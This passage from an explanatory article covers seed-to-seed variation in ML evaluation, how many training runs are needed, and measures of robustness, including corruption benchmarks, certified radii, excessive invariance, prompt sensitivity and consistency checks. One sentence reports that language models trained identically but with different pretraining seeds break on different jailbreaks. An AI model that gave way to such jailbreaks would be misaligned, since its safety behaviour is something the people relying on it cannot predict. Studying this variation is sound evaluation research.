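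Accuracy varied less than measured robustness partly because Le and Cao stopped training each digit network once it reached 99.4 percent accuracy on the test set. They also gave the program five minutes per input and counted only completed proofs, so some of the variation in measured robustness may reflect how hard a network is to analyse rather than how robust it is.

The choice of perturbation size matters too. The average share of certified inputs fell from 81.6 percent at size 0.006 to 22.3 percent at size 0.008, or about 30 points for each increase of 0.001. The standard deviation of 28.8 points at size 0.007 therefore corresponds, very roughly, to a difference of 0.001, or about 14 percent, in the perturbation size the networks can withstand. The ten networks might have looked much more alike if Le and Cao had measured the largest perturbation each one withstands.

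Le and Cao compare their standard deviations with the improvements in certified robustness that 11 other papers report. The largest improvement in each paper was between 2.0 and 9.9 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. The comparison is a good reason to doubt small improvements, but it does not show that any particular one was due to chance. Le and Cao trained their networks in the ordinary way, whereas the 11 papers propose methods for increasing certified robustness, and scores may vary less under those methods. Researchers can find out only by repeating the methods with several seeds.

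Fairness scores, which compare a model's results for different groups of people, also vary between training runs. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports on ten training runs of a classifier of skin conditions. Accuracy within some skin types varied more than overall accuracy, so some of the ten models would appear less fair than others. To check whether the small size of the groups explained this, the paper shuffled the skin types among the photographs and measured the variation again. The real variation clearly exceeded the shuffled variation only for skin type IV (p = 0.03). One such result among four skin types is weak evidence, and the paper calls it exploratory.

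Their evidence from language models is stronger. They made 100 versions of a model that rates how similar two sentences are, then measured how closely each version's associations between professions and gender followed employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions, although they all did their main task about equally well. An auditor who saw only one version could have found a mild or a strong gender association. Cooper (2024), in *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness*, connects this kind of arbitrariness in machine learning to due process and legal rules against arbitrary decisions.

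Safety behaviour can also vary between training runs. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that language models with the same data and the same safety training differed noticeably in which requests they refused when different seeds were used in pretraining, the long first stage of training.

### How much of the variation is luck with the test set?

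Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most of the variation in accuracy is harmless. In his view, a fully trained network that scores above average has usually been lucky with the test images and will do no better than average on new ones.

In one study, a researcher trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42 percent, the standard deviation 0.149 points, and the gap between the best and worst run 1.4 points. He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some networks were really better, those that did well on one half should also have done well on the other. But the top quarter of networks on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second.

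Jordan explains this by treating errors as independent coin flips. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If a network's error on one image doesn't affect its chance of an error on another, the variance of its error rate on n images (the square of the standard deviation) is

(1/n²) × [ε₁(1 − ε₁) + ε₂(1 − ε₂) + … + εₙ(1 − εₙ)].

For the CIFAR-10 networks, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan subtracts the predicted variance from the observed one to estimate how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of similar images. The resulting standard deviation is only 0.033 points.

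The result applies to networks that have finished training. After 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the standard deviation was 0.56 points, and coin flips explained only 0.22. Jordan estimates that the real standard deviation was 0.52 points. Coakley and Gundersen also found that ResNet20's range fell from 11.0 points after 10 passes to 1.2 after 200, but some of their forecasting networks varied more when trained for longer.

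Jordan's argument also concerns average accuracy only. It does not remove the churn that Zhuang and colleagues measured between equally accurate networks.

His result does not apply to robustness in general, and he reports an exception. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet photographs, he estimates a real standard deviation of 0.034 points on ordinary test images and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. He does not know why networks differ more on data unlike their training data.

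The coin-flip formula can be used to check the other robustness results. If the average score is p, independent luck on n items can produce a standard deviation of at most √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50,000 pixelated images and an average accuracy of 19.7 percent, the maximum is 0.18 points. The observed standard deviation was 2.4 points, so those networks really differed in how well they handled pixelation. For the digit networks, the maximum is 5 points and the observed standard deviation was 28.8. Le and Cao also split their 100 inputs into halves, as Jordan had done. Digit networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of at least 0.97.

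The results for the Mars networks are less clear. At five of the six perturbation sizes, their standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and chance variation from testing on 100 inputs could account for 4 to 5 of those points. The correlation between halves was as low as 0.31 at one size. With only ten networks, a 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.8, which is consistent with both pure chance and large real differences between the networks.

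A larger test set reduces the variation due to luck with the test items, but not the real differences between models. To average those out, a developer has to train more models.

### Pairing the two procedures

A developer can also reduce chance variation by exposing both procedures to the same chance events. Let A and B be the scores of one model from each procedure, and μ_A and μ_B the averages over all possible runs and test sets. The variance of the difference is

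Var(A − B) = E[((A − μ_A) − (B − μ_B))²] = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

where E denotes the average over those runs and test sets. The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if A tends to score high when B does. Pairing helps to the extent that it makes the covariance positive.

Test items are the easiest thing to pair, and pairing them helps because a blurred photograph is usually hard for both models. In the clinic example, A is right on 720 of the 800 agreed photographs and B on 688. Suppose both are right on the same 660, so that only A is right on 60 and only B on 28. If the models were tested on separate sets of 800 photographs, the standard error of the four-point difference (its standard deviation over repeated samples of photographs) would be 1.6 points. With the same photographs for both, it is 1.2 points. The clinic would need nearly twice as many photographs for each model to get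 the same standard error from separate sets.

The same applies to perturbations that do not depend on the model. If the clinic adds random noise to its photographs, it should give A and B the same noisy copies. If a tester instead searches for the change that most harms a particular model, each model needs its own perturbations, but the limit on the size of the change and the effort spent on the search should be the same for both. In a theoretical example in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a small shift in the data tripled the error of the model it was designed against and barely affected another model that differed only in its random weights.

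If both procedures use the same data and batch size, each pair of runs can use the training data in the same order. This may barely reduce the variance, because small differences between runs can grow during training. Jordan confirmed an earlier finding that a tiny change in the starting weights can be enough to produce the usual variation between runs, although this depends on how long training lasts.

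Sharing a seed is even less likely to help when the architectures differ. Seed 42 gives ResNet20 and ResNet56 different starting weights because the networks have different numbers of weights. The developer can check whether pairing helped by computing the correlation between the two procedures' scores across the shared seeds. If the correlation is near zero, pairing did not reduce the number of runs needed, though it did no harm.

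Pairing is more promising for language models, which developers usually pretrain once and then fine-tune (train further for a particular task). The 100 versions in the gender experiment came from five pretraining runs with 20 fine-tuning runs each, and scores differed systematically between the pretraining runs. A developer comparing two fine-tuning methods should therefore apply both to each of several pretrained models. Twenty fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model do not count as 20 runs of the whole procedure, because they all share the random effects of the same pretraining run.

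### Calculating the number of runs

Suppose a developer runs each of two training procedures n times with independent seeds, and each procedure's scores have standard deviation s. The average of n scores has variance s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2s²/n and standard error √(2s²/n). By convention, the developer reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens in 5 percent of comparisons between equally good procedures.

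The developer also wants a good chance of noticing a real difference, d. For an 80 percent chance, d has to exceed that threshold by another 0.84 standard errors:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) √(2s²/n),

and so

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d² ≈ 15.7 s²/d².

If s and d are both 0.1 points, each procedure needs about 16 runs. The table applies the formula to some of the standard deviations above, using example values of d.

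| Score | s, in points | d, in points | Approximate runs per procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified robustness, Mars frost (Le and Cao) | 11.8 | 10 | 22 |
| Accuracy of ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 (Coakley and Gundersen) | 0.61 | 0.5 | 23 |
| Accuracy of ResNet-50 on pixelated images (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*) | 2.4 | 1 | 90 |
| Certified robustness, digits (Le and Cao) | 28.8 | 10 | 130 |

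Halving the difference to be detected, d, quadruples the number of runs, so detecting a five-point improvement in the certified robustness of the digit networks would take about 520 runs per procedure. If the scores are paired and have correlation ρ, the developer needs n(1 − ρ) pairs of runs instead of n runs per procedure. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce 130 pairs to 65.

The formula assumes that the difference between the averages is normally distributed. This is usually close to true for averages of many runs, even if single scores are not normally distributed, but it may not be for averages of a few runs from a distribution with a long tail. The formula also assumes that s is known. A developer who estimates s from the same runs needs slightly more of them, 17 instead of 16 in the simplest case.

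A poor estimate of s matters far more. With ten normally distributed scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for s runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Because the formula squares s, the number of runs needed could be anywhere from about half to more than three times the calculated number. The figure of 130 is based on only ten networks, so it gives little more than the order of magnitude.

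Developers can sometimes predict s for accuracy without repeated runs. Jordan shows that for a task with two classes, the variance between fully trained networks is approximately the error rate divided by 2n, where n is now the number of test items. He assumes the runs are calibrated as a group, so that of the images which 30 percent of runs label "cat", 30 percent are cats. If the clinic only needed to know whether a patient should see a doctor, an error rate of 10 percent on 800 photographs would give a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The developer would need about ten runs per procedure to detect a difference of one point. This method does not work for robustness scores such as those for pixelated images, where the models really differ.

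These numbers are for comparing averages. Finding out how bad an unlucky run can be takes more runs. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one run from the worst 5 percent, a developer needs 59 runs, whatever the shape of the distribution, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05.

### Choosing the best seed

If the developers of A try many seeds and publish only the best result, while the developers of B train once, A has an unfair advantage. For normally distributed scores, the best of 10 runs is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.5 above. With Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, picking the best of 100 seeds would add nearly 0.4 percentage points to the published accuracy and almost nothing to the accuracy on new images.

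Le and Cao also reject the practice of choosing among seeds for certified robustness. They argue that it amounts to tuning the procedure after seeing the test results, and that the chosen model may not keep its lead on other data. Both objections are sound if the developer then claims that the procedure is better, but they are weaker if the goal is one good model. The best digit networks kept their lead on the other half of the inputs, so choosing among seeds would have produced a more certifiable network.

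Jordan draws the same distinction for two sizes of the language model BERT. He fine-tuned each 1,000 times to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. He estimates that the real standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model, so the best run would mostly be a lucky one. For the larger model he estimates 2.08 points, so it made sense to train several times and keep the best model.

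The remedy is to choose the seed using one set of data and report the score on a separate set. A comparison of training procedures should also give each procedure the same number of runs. Developers can prevent hidden selection by publishing their list of seeds before training starts and reporting every run, including failed ones.

### What exact reproducibility adds

Making training reproducible can leave less compute for repeated runs. At Open-1B's slowdown, a developer could complete six ordinary runs in the time it takes to do one that is reproducible on any hardware, and would learn more from the six when comparing two averages. Deterministic training on a single type of machine takes much less compute.

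Coakley and Gundersen changed one factor at a time. Because they had fixed the software and hardware, they could attribute all the variation within an experiment to the seed. A developer can also use separate seeds for the starting weights and the data order, then hold one fixed while varying the other. This helps explain where the variation comes from, but estimating its size still takes many runs.

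Outsiders can also check a reported score by repeating the run, much as auditors can check Open-1B's training steps. An exact match shows that the score was not mistyped. It doesn't show whether researchers reported only the best of several runs, because a lucky run can be repeated as exactly as any other.

Recovering the same trained models also helps researchers who disagree about how to measure robustness. Suppose someone proposes a new robustness metric after a comparison of A and B with 20 training runs each. If researchers score the same 40 models with the new metric, any change in the ranking must come from the metric, whereas with 40 new models it might come from random variation in training. Saving the finished models takes less computation than retraining them. Exact retraining is useful when nobody kept the models, or when the metric requires a checkpoint from earlier in training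 that nobody saved.

### Comparing released models or training procedures

The clinic that will install A or B as delivered does not need any further training runs, because it is comparing two particular models and the seeds that produced them no longer matter. It is still uncertain how well the test photographs represent future patients. If both models are right on the same 660 photographs, the 95 percent confidence interval for A's lead runs from about 1.7 to 6.3 points. The clinic can narrow this interval by testing both models on more photographs, but the result will still apply only to photographs on which dermatologists agree.

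A claim that A's procedure is better than B's is subject to both this uncertainty and the variation between training runs. Averaging over 16 runs of each procedure reduces the effect of variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from the choice of photographs, because all 32 models are tested on the same 800. With only one model from each procedure, a developer cannot separate the effect of the procedure from chance variation between runs. The same limit applies to claims that one company's method produces safer language models than another's, if the evidence is a single released model from each.

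A clinic whose supplier retrains A every month is in effect choosing a training procedure, as a developer does, and this month's test results may not hold for next month's model. Before relying on B's greater stability in the darkening test, the clinic should ask both suppliers for results from several training runs, or repeat the test on each new model before installing it.

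## Which robustness measures work without correct answers, and what do they assume instead?

Robustness measures that need no labels, such as the clinic's darkening test, assume that the perturbation leaves the correct answer unchanged, so any change in diagnosis counts as a fault. Many measures that use labels make the same assumption, because testers usually compare the model's diagnosis of the darkened photograph with the original label rather than asking a dermatologist to look again.

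### Accuracy on altered images

The simplest labelled measure is accuracy under perturbation. The tester applies a change c to every test image and counts how often the model still gives the original label:

accuracy under c = (number of images i for which f(c(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / n.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a benchmark on this idea. They altered ImageNet images in 15 ways, including blur, fog and several kinds of noise, each at five levels of severity. Some of these changes are harder to cope with than others, so they divided a model's error rates by those of AlexNet, an older network. If E(s, c) is the model's error rate for change c at severity s, its corruption error is

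CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [E_AlexNet(1, c) + … + E_AlexNet(5, c)].

The mean corruption error averages a model's error relative to AlexNet's over the 15 types of image corruption. AlexNet scores 100 percent by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7 percent in 2019. On unaltered images it made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet (23.9 against 43.5 percent), so it lost much of its advantage on corrupted images.

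A second version, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each network's error rate on unaltered images from its error rates on altered ones, so it measures how much worse the network does when images are altered. On this score the ResNets were no better than AlexNet. They made fewer errors on altered images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

The original label does not always fit the altered image. Hendrycks and Dietterich mention that fog often obscures the object. If it hides a bird completely, nobody could name the bird from the picture, but the benchmark still counts any answer other than the original label as an error.

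### Counting changed answers

For smaller changes, Hendrycks and Dietterich dropped the labels. They turned each image into a sequence of more than 30 frames in which, for example, the picture slowly brightens or slides sideways one pixel at a time. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the prediction changes. For m sequences of n frames each,

FP = (number of frames whose prediction differs from that of the frame before) / (m(n − 1)).

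A network's flip rate is its flip probability divided by AlexNet's. *AugMix* (2019), which proposes a way of processing training images to make networks more robust, reports the same measure alongside the corruption error.

The score depends on which frames the tester compares. Suppose a model answers "eczema" for the first 15 frames of a 31-frame sequence and "psoriasis" for the other 16. Comparing neighbouring frames gives one flip in 30 comparisons, or 3 percent, while comparing every later frame with the first gives 16, or 53 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich use the second method only for random noise, where neighbouring frames have no natural order. A clinic worried about a gradual drift towards the wrong diagnosis would also want to use it for changes in brightness.

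### Robustness at equal accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example of two models tested on ordinary images and then on images from a new source. The first falls from 80 to 75 percent accuracy and the second from 90 to 76 percent. The second is still slightly more accurate, but it has lost far more. To separate robustness from accuracy, they ask whether a model does better on the new images than ordinary models that are equally accurate on the old ones. If acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the old and new images, and β(x) is the accuracy on new images that one would expect of an ordinary model with accuracy x on old ones, then

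effective robustness = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Suppose ordinary models with 80 percent accuracy typically reach 68 percent on the new images, and those with 90 percent reach 78 percent. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second −2. These values of β are invented. Taori and colleagues estimated the real ones from 78 ImageNet networks that had no special training for robustness.

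This measure needs labels for both sets of images. It does not assume that a change preserves the correct answer, because people reviewed the labels of the new images. It depends on the choice of ordinary models, since a different group would give a different β.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks and found that robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, was at best a weak guide to robustness on naturally different images. This is a serious problem for label-free testing because flip probability needs two versions of the same image, and a photograph from a new clinic has no earlier version. Without labels, testers can therefore measure stability mainly under artificial changes.

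Video is an exception, because neighbouring frames are natural pairs. On one set of videos, networks trained to resist deliberate attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50 networks with such training lost less accuracy between frames because they started out less accurate, and on the hardest frames they were on average 8.5 points less accurate than the same network without it.

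### The worst possible change

Benchmarks with a fixed list of changes do not show what a determined attacker could do. Adversarial accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every change δ up to a chosen size ε:

adversarial accuracy = (number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε) / n.

The size ‖δ‖ may be the largest change to any single pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the square root of the sum of all squared changes (the ℓ2 norm). Nobody can try every δ, so testers run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the model fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had survived earlier ones. A reported adversarial accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true adversarial accuracy.

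Replacing yᵢ with the model's own answer f(xᵢ) gives a measure that needs no labels, the share s of images on which no permitted change alters the prediction. Le and Cao's certified robustness, which varied so much between seeds, also compares a network's predictions with its own answers on the original images. An image counts towards adversarial accuracy only if the model classifies the original correctly and keeps that prediction under every permitted change, so adversarial accuracy cannot exceed s. A tester who also knows the ordinary accuracy a can work out that adversarial accuracy lies between a + s − 1 and the smaller of a and s. If a is 90 percent and s is 80 percent, adversarial accuracy is between 70 and 80 percent, but a tester without labels knows only that it is at most 80 percent.

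### The certified radius

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. To classify a photograph x, g adds random noise to many copies of it, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most common answer to a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every change with an ℓ2 size below

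R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the curve to its left. Suppose σ = 0.5, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and f answers "eczema" for 90 percent of the noisy copies and "psoriasis" for the other 10 percent. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Any change smaller than 0.64 leaves g's output as "eczema". A change of that size could alter one pixel by 163 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 levels each.

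The proof uses the worst classifier that answers "eczema" on 90 percent of the noisy copies. Changing the photograph by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. The share of "eczema" answers falls most if the boundary between the two answers is flat and at right angles to the move, in which case it drops to Φ(1.28 − d/σ). This stays above one half as long as d is less than 1.28σ, which is 0.64.

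Testers have to estimate pA. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which draws 100,000 noisy copies and replaces pA with a lower estimate that has a 0.1 percent chance of being too high. If this estimate is not above one half, the program abstains. Even when all 100,000 answers agree, the lower estimate is only 99.993 percent, so the largest radius the procedure can certify with σ = 0.5 is about 1.9.

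The formula for R contains no label, so if the most common answer is wrong, the radius guarantees that the model will keep giving that wrong answer. Researchers use labels when they report certified accuracy, the share of test images that g classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. For their ImageNet classifiers, Cohen and colleagues reported 49 percent at r = 0.5 and 12 percent at r = 3. The larger radius required more noise, which lowered ordinary accuracy from 67 to 44 percent. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) includes the label in the guarantee itself and defines the radius only for images that the model classifies correctly.

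### A classifier that always gives the same answer

A classifier that answers "eczema" to every photograph is a simple test of these measures. The table shows how it would score on 1,000 equally common classes, where it would be right 0.1 percent of the time.

| Measure | Labels needed? | Score of the constant classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under perturbation | Yes | 0.1 percent |
| Mean corruption error | Yes | Worse than AlexNet |
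| Relative corruption error | Yes | 0, which is perfect |
| Flip probability | No | 0, which is perfect |
| Effective robustness | Yes, for both sets of images | At most 0.1 points |
| Adversarial accuracy | Yes | 0.1 percent |
| Certified radius | No | Infinite in theory |
| Certified accuracy | Yes | 0.1 percent at any radius |

A classifier that always gives the same answer gets the best possible score on both label-free measures. It also gets the best possible relative corruption error, which does use labels, because its error rate is the same on corrupted inputs as on clean ones. Cohen and colleagues note that the certified radius R grows without limit as pA, the probability that the classifier returns its most likely answer under noise, approaches 1. This requires a classifier that gives the same answer almost everywhere.

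Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use the constant classifier, which gives every input the same answer, to distinguish two faults. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the correct answer does not. It is excessively invariant if its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes. Stability tests detect only the first fault, so they miss the constant classifier's extreme invariance.

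Even without labels, the clinic would notice a classifier that always gives the same answer. A classifier whose answers do not depend on a mole's colour is harder to notice. It would pass every test that changes only the colour, although colour can matter to the diagnosis.

### Small changes that alter the correct answer

Useful classifiers can also be excessively invariant. Suppose a model classifies an image x correctly, and a certificate proves that its answer stays the same for all changes up to size ε. If one of those changes turns x into something people would label differently, the certificate guarantees that the model is wrong about the new image.

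In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues looked for such changes in the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the most similar training image of a different digit, after allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then altered the test digit to look more like that image, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

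Forty people then classified altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as a success if at least 70 percent of them agreed on a new digit. The program succeeded with 37 percent of its images and the researcher with 88 percent.

Tramèr and colleagues gave the altered digits to a network proven to be 87 percent accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The network gave the original test label for 96 percent of the program's images, as the proof would suggest. But its answers matched the people's for only 63 percent of those images, and for 12 percent of the images made by hand, about the rate expected from random guessing. The proof was mathematically correct, but the 87 percent refers to the original labels, many of which no longer applied.

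These figures do not estimate how often the network would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers chose the changes to alter the digit. A limit of 0.4 is also generous, since it allows white to become fairly dark grey. At a limit of 0.3, the program succeeded on only 21 percent of its images.

More worryingly, on digits that people had reclassified at the 0.3 limit, a network with no defence agreed with them 33 percent of the time, while five networks designed to be robust agreed between 0 and 19 percent of the time. That comparison involves a few dozen images at most, but in further tests, networks trained to withstand larger changes agreed with people less often. Even a network trained against changes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than one with no defence.

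### Choosing which changes to test

The natural response is to certify only smaller changes. If no change within the limit can alter the correct answer, the guarantee means what users expect. Cohen and colleagues' largest ImageNet radius was 3, whereas Tramèr and colleagues needed an ℓ2 change of 19, apparently on the same pixel scale, to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple. Such radii look safe for photographs of large objects, but a sign of melanoma may cover only a few pixels. The safe limit also differs between images. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits much easier to turn into one another than others. A single limit for a whole dataset therefore has to be small enough for the image whose correct answer is easiest to change. Even with a smaller limit, a model can still be excessively invariant to changes beyond it.

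Testers can also define the permitted changes by whether they preserve an input's meaning, instead of by their size. A small rotation may alter many pixels without turning a 3 into a 5. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to the training of their robust networks, the networks agreed with people more often. However, the networks trained against large changes still did worse than a network with no defence.

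They also show that defining harmless changes in general is as hard as solving the original task. Suppose a distance measure placed every image closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With one labelled example per class, a program could then classify any new image perfectly by finding the nearest example. A tester therefore has to justify each kind of change separately, for instance by arguing that dimming a lamp does not alter a patient's skin disease. Even then, the dimmer photograph may hide the redness that a dermatologist needs to make the diagnosis.

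To test these arguments, the clinic could ask dermatologists to compare 100 randomly chosen photographs with their darkened copies and decide whether the diagnosis should change. This is easier than labelling because the dermatologists don't have to name the condition. If they find no changes, the clinic can be 95 percent confident that darkening alters the diagnosis in fewer than 3 percent of photographs. The clinic should include some pairs of identical copies, since a dermatologist may diagnose the same photograph differently on different days.

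Dermatologists can check a random sample to see whether a fixed change such as darkening preserves the diagnosis, but a random sample cannot support a certificate covering every change up to a given size. Most of those changes are meaningless noise, so dermatologists could inspect thousands and miss the few that alter the diagnosis. Someone has to look for those few deliberately, and in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment a person with an image editor was much better at this kind of search than a program.

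### Rewording questions for language models

With language models, testers vary the wording or format of a question and check whether the answer changes. This is called prompt sensitivity. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, wrote 24 versions of each question. They paraphrased it, changed the worked examples that came before it, inserted random characters, or adjusted the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Their main measure is

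output consistency = (number of questions with equivalent answers to all 24 versions) / n.

Checking whether a model gives the same answer to all 24 versions of an input needs no labels, but a model that calls every film review positive scores 100 percent. The check assumes that all 24 versions have the same correct answer. Adding random characters to a question is unlikely to change its meaning, but paraphrasing it can. For example, "Is this mole dangerous?" and "Is this mole cancerous?" may have different correct answers.

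Output consistency is a strict measure. If a model gives the same answer to only 23 of the 24 versions of every question, it scores zero. A more lenient score, the average share of versions that receive the most common answer, would be 96 percent. Adding versions can lower the strict score but never raise it, so results from tests with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

### Does robustness follow from performance?

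Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that robustness emerges once a model has mastered a task, so researchers may not need to pay it much separate attention. They tested nine models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, from film reviews to graduate-level science. Across the 54 pairs of model and dataset, performance accounted for 92.4 percent of the variation in output consistency. On the film reviews, every model was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, and output consistency ranged from 81 to 94 percent.

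Part of this relationship is arithmetic. If a question has one correct answer, a model that answers it inconsistently must get at least one of the 24 versions wrong. The share of inconsistent questions therefore cannot exceed 24 times the error rate. An accuracy of 99.9 percent guarantees a consistency of at least 97.6 percent, but an accuracy of 96 percent guarantees only 4 percent. Consistency on the film reviews is far above the guaranteed minimum.

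They also exceed the chance level that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated, but this is a weak test because the calculation treats all questions as equally hard. A model that was right 96 percent of the time, independently for each of 24 versions of a question, would be consistent on about 0.96²⁴, or 38 percent, of questions. A model that always gave the same wrong answers to the same four questions in 100 would have the same accuracy and perfect consistency. Beating the chance level may therefore show only that errors cluster on hard questions.

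The datasets also vary widely in difficulty, which makes a strong overall correlation easier to obtain. Someone choosing between two models for one task needs to know whether the correlation holds within that task, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues report a clear exception. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two open models from OpenAI differed by one point in performance, but the larger was consistent on 78 percent of questions and the smaller on 56 percent. With 100 questions, a gap of 22 points is unlikely to be due to chance. In an earlier benchmark of questions about tables, however, models with similar performance usually had similar robustness. The study did not include closed models or deliberate attacks.

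Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, provide evidence against a close link within a task. In some of their tests, a model had to choose the better of two answers, and they presented every pair in both orders. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the model chose the same answer both times. Consistent accuracy is the share for which it chose the right answer both times. If the model always chooses one of the two, each pair on which it switches gives one right choice and one wrong, so

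accuracy = consistent accuracy + (1 − consistency)/2.

Models with similar accuracy can therefore differ widely in consistency. On the JudgeBench dataset, four versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had accuracies between 48.2 and 50.2 percent, about what guessing would achieve, but their consistency ranged from 15.7 to 56.1 percent. The higher consistency came about equally from repeated mistakes and repeated correct choices. The most consistent version chose the right answer both times for 28.2 percent of pairs and the wrong answer both times for 27.9 percent, compared with 7.1 and 8.6 percent for the least consistent version.

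These versions had clearly not mastered JudgeBench, so the result does not refute the claim about mastered tasks. On the easier PreferenceBench, however, two versions with similar accuracy (82.2 and 81.6 percent) differed widely in consistency (85.1 and 69.1 percent). Consistency varied much less between versions at higher accuracy. On a set of science questions, all versions of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, scored between 93.9 and 96.1 percent, and the most common answer appeared in at least 95.8 percent of the possible orders. This supports Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, although it uses the more lenient measure.

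Reordering can also reveal a fault that rewording doesn't. A model that always chooses the first answer has a consistency of zero when the order is reversed, because a consistent model would choose the same answer in either position. But a model that always chooses the longer answer still scores 100 percent. Consistency also depends on the kind of reordering. After Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to be more consistent, its consistency on JudgeBench was 79.0 percent when only the letters attached to the answers changed, and 45.5 percent when only their positions did.

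Even where robustness follows performance, the relationship is of little use without ground truth, because measuring performance requires correct answers. Inferring accuracy from consistency is also unreliable, since a model can make the same mistake in every version of a question.

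## Can checks of consistency replace correct answers?

Checks of consistency can prove that a model has made a mistake when nobody knows the right answer, but they cannot prove that it is right. The clinic's darkening test is a simple example, because it requires the same diagnosis before and after the darkening. Other checks require more complex relations between answers. For example, the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1, and a longer criminal record should not make it easier for a suspect to get bail.

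### Metamorphic and differential testing

In metamorphic testing, testers state a relation that correct outputs must satisfy, run the program on groups of related inputs, and count the groups whose outputs break the relation. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed the method for programs whose outputs are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a road map. On a large map, it is hard to confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road is equally long in both directions, the distance from x to y must equal the distance from y to x. If the route from x to y passes through v, the distances from x to v and from v to y must add up to the total. These tests can expose a program that updates its distances wrongly, but a program that doubles every distance passes both.

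Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, state the logic in a general form. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the unknown correct answers for the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. A consistency rule has a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the answers, such that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

A model f breaks the rule if P holds for the inputs but Q does not hold for f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). The correct answers y₁, …, yₙ would satisfy Q, so at least one of the model's answers must be wrong, although the tester cannot tell which. Wrong answers can also satisfy Q, so passing the check does not show that the answers are correct. In Barr and colleagues' terms, such a check is a complete oracle but not a sound one, because it accepts every correct group of answers along with many incorrect ones.

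The proof also depends on the rule being true, which it is not if, for example, a paraphrase changes a question's meaning.

Differential testing instead gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and looks for disagreements. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to 15 neural networks trained on five datasets, including photographs, road scenes and malicious files. The program altered an unlabelled input step by step until one network's answer differed from the others', while also trying to activate as many parts of the networks as possible. On average, it found a disagreement within a second on an ordinary laptop. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a road image but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

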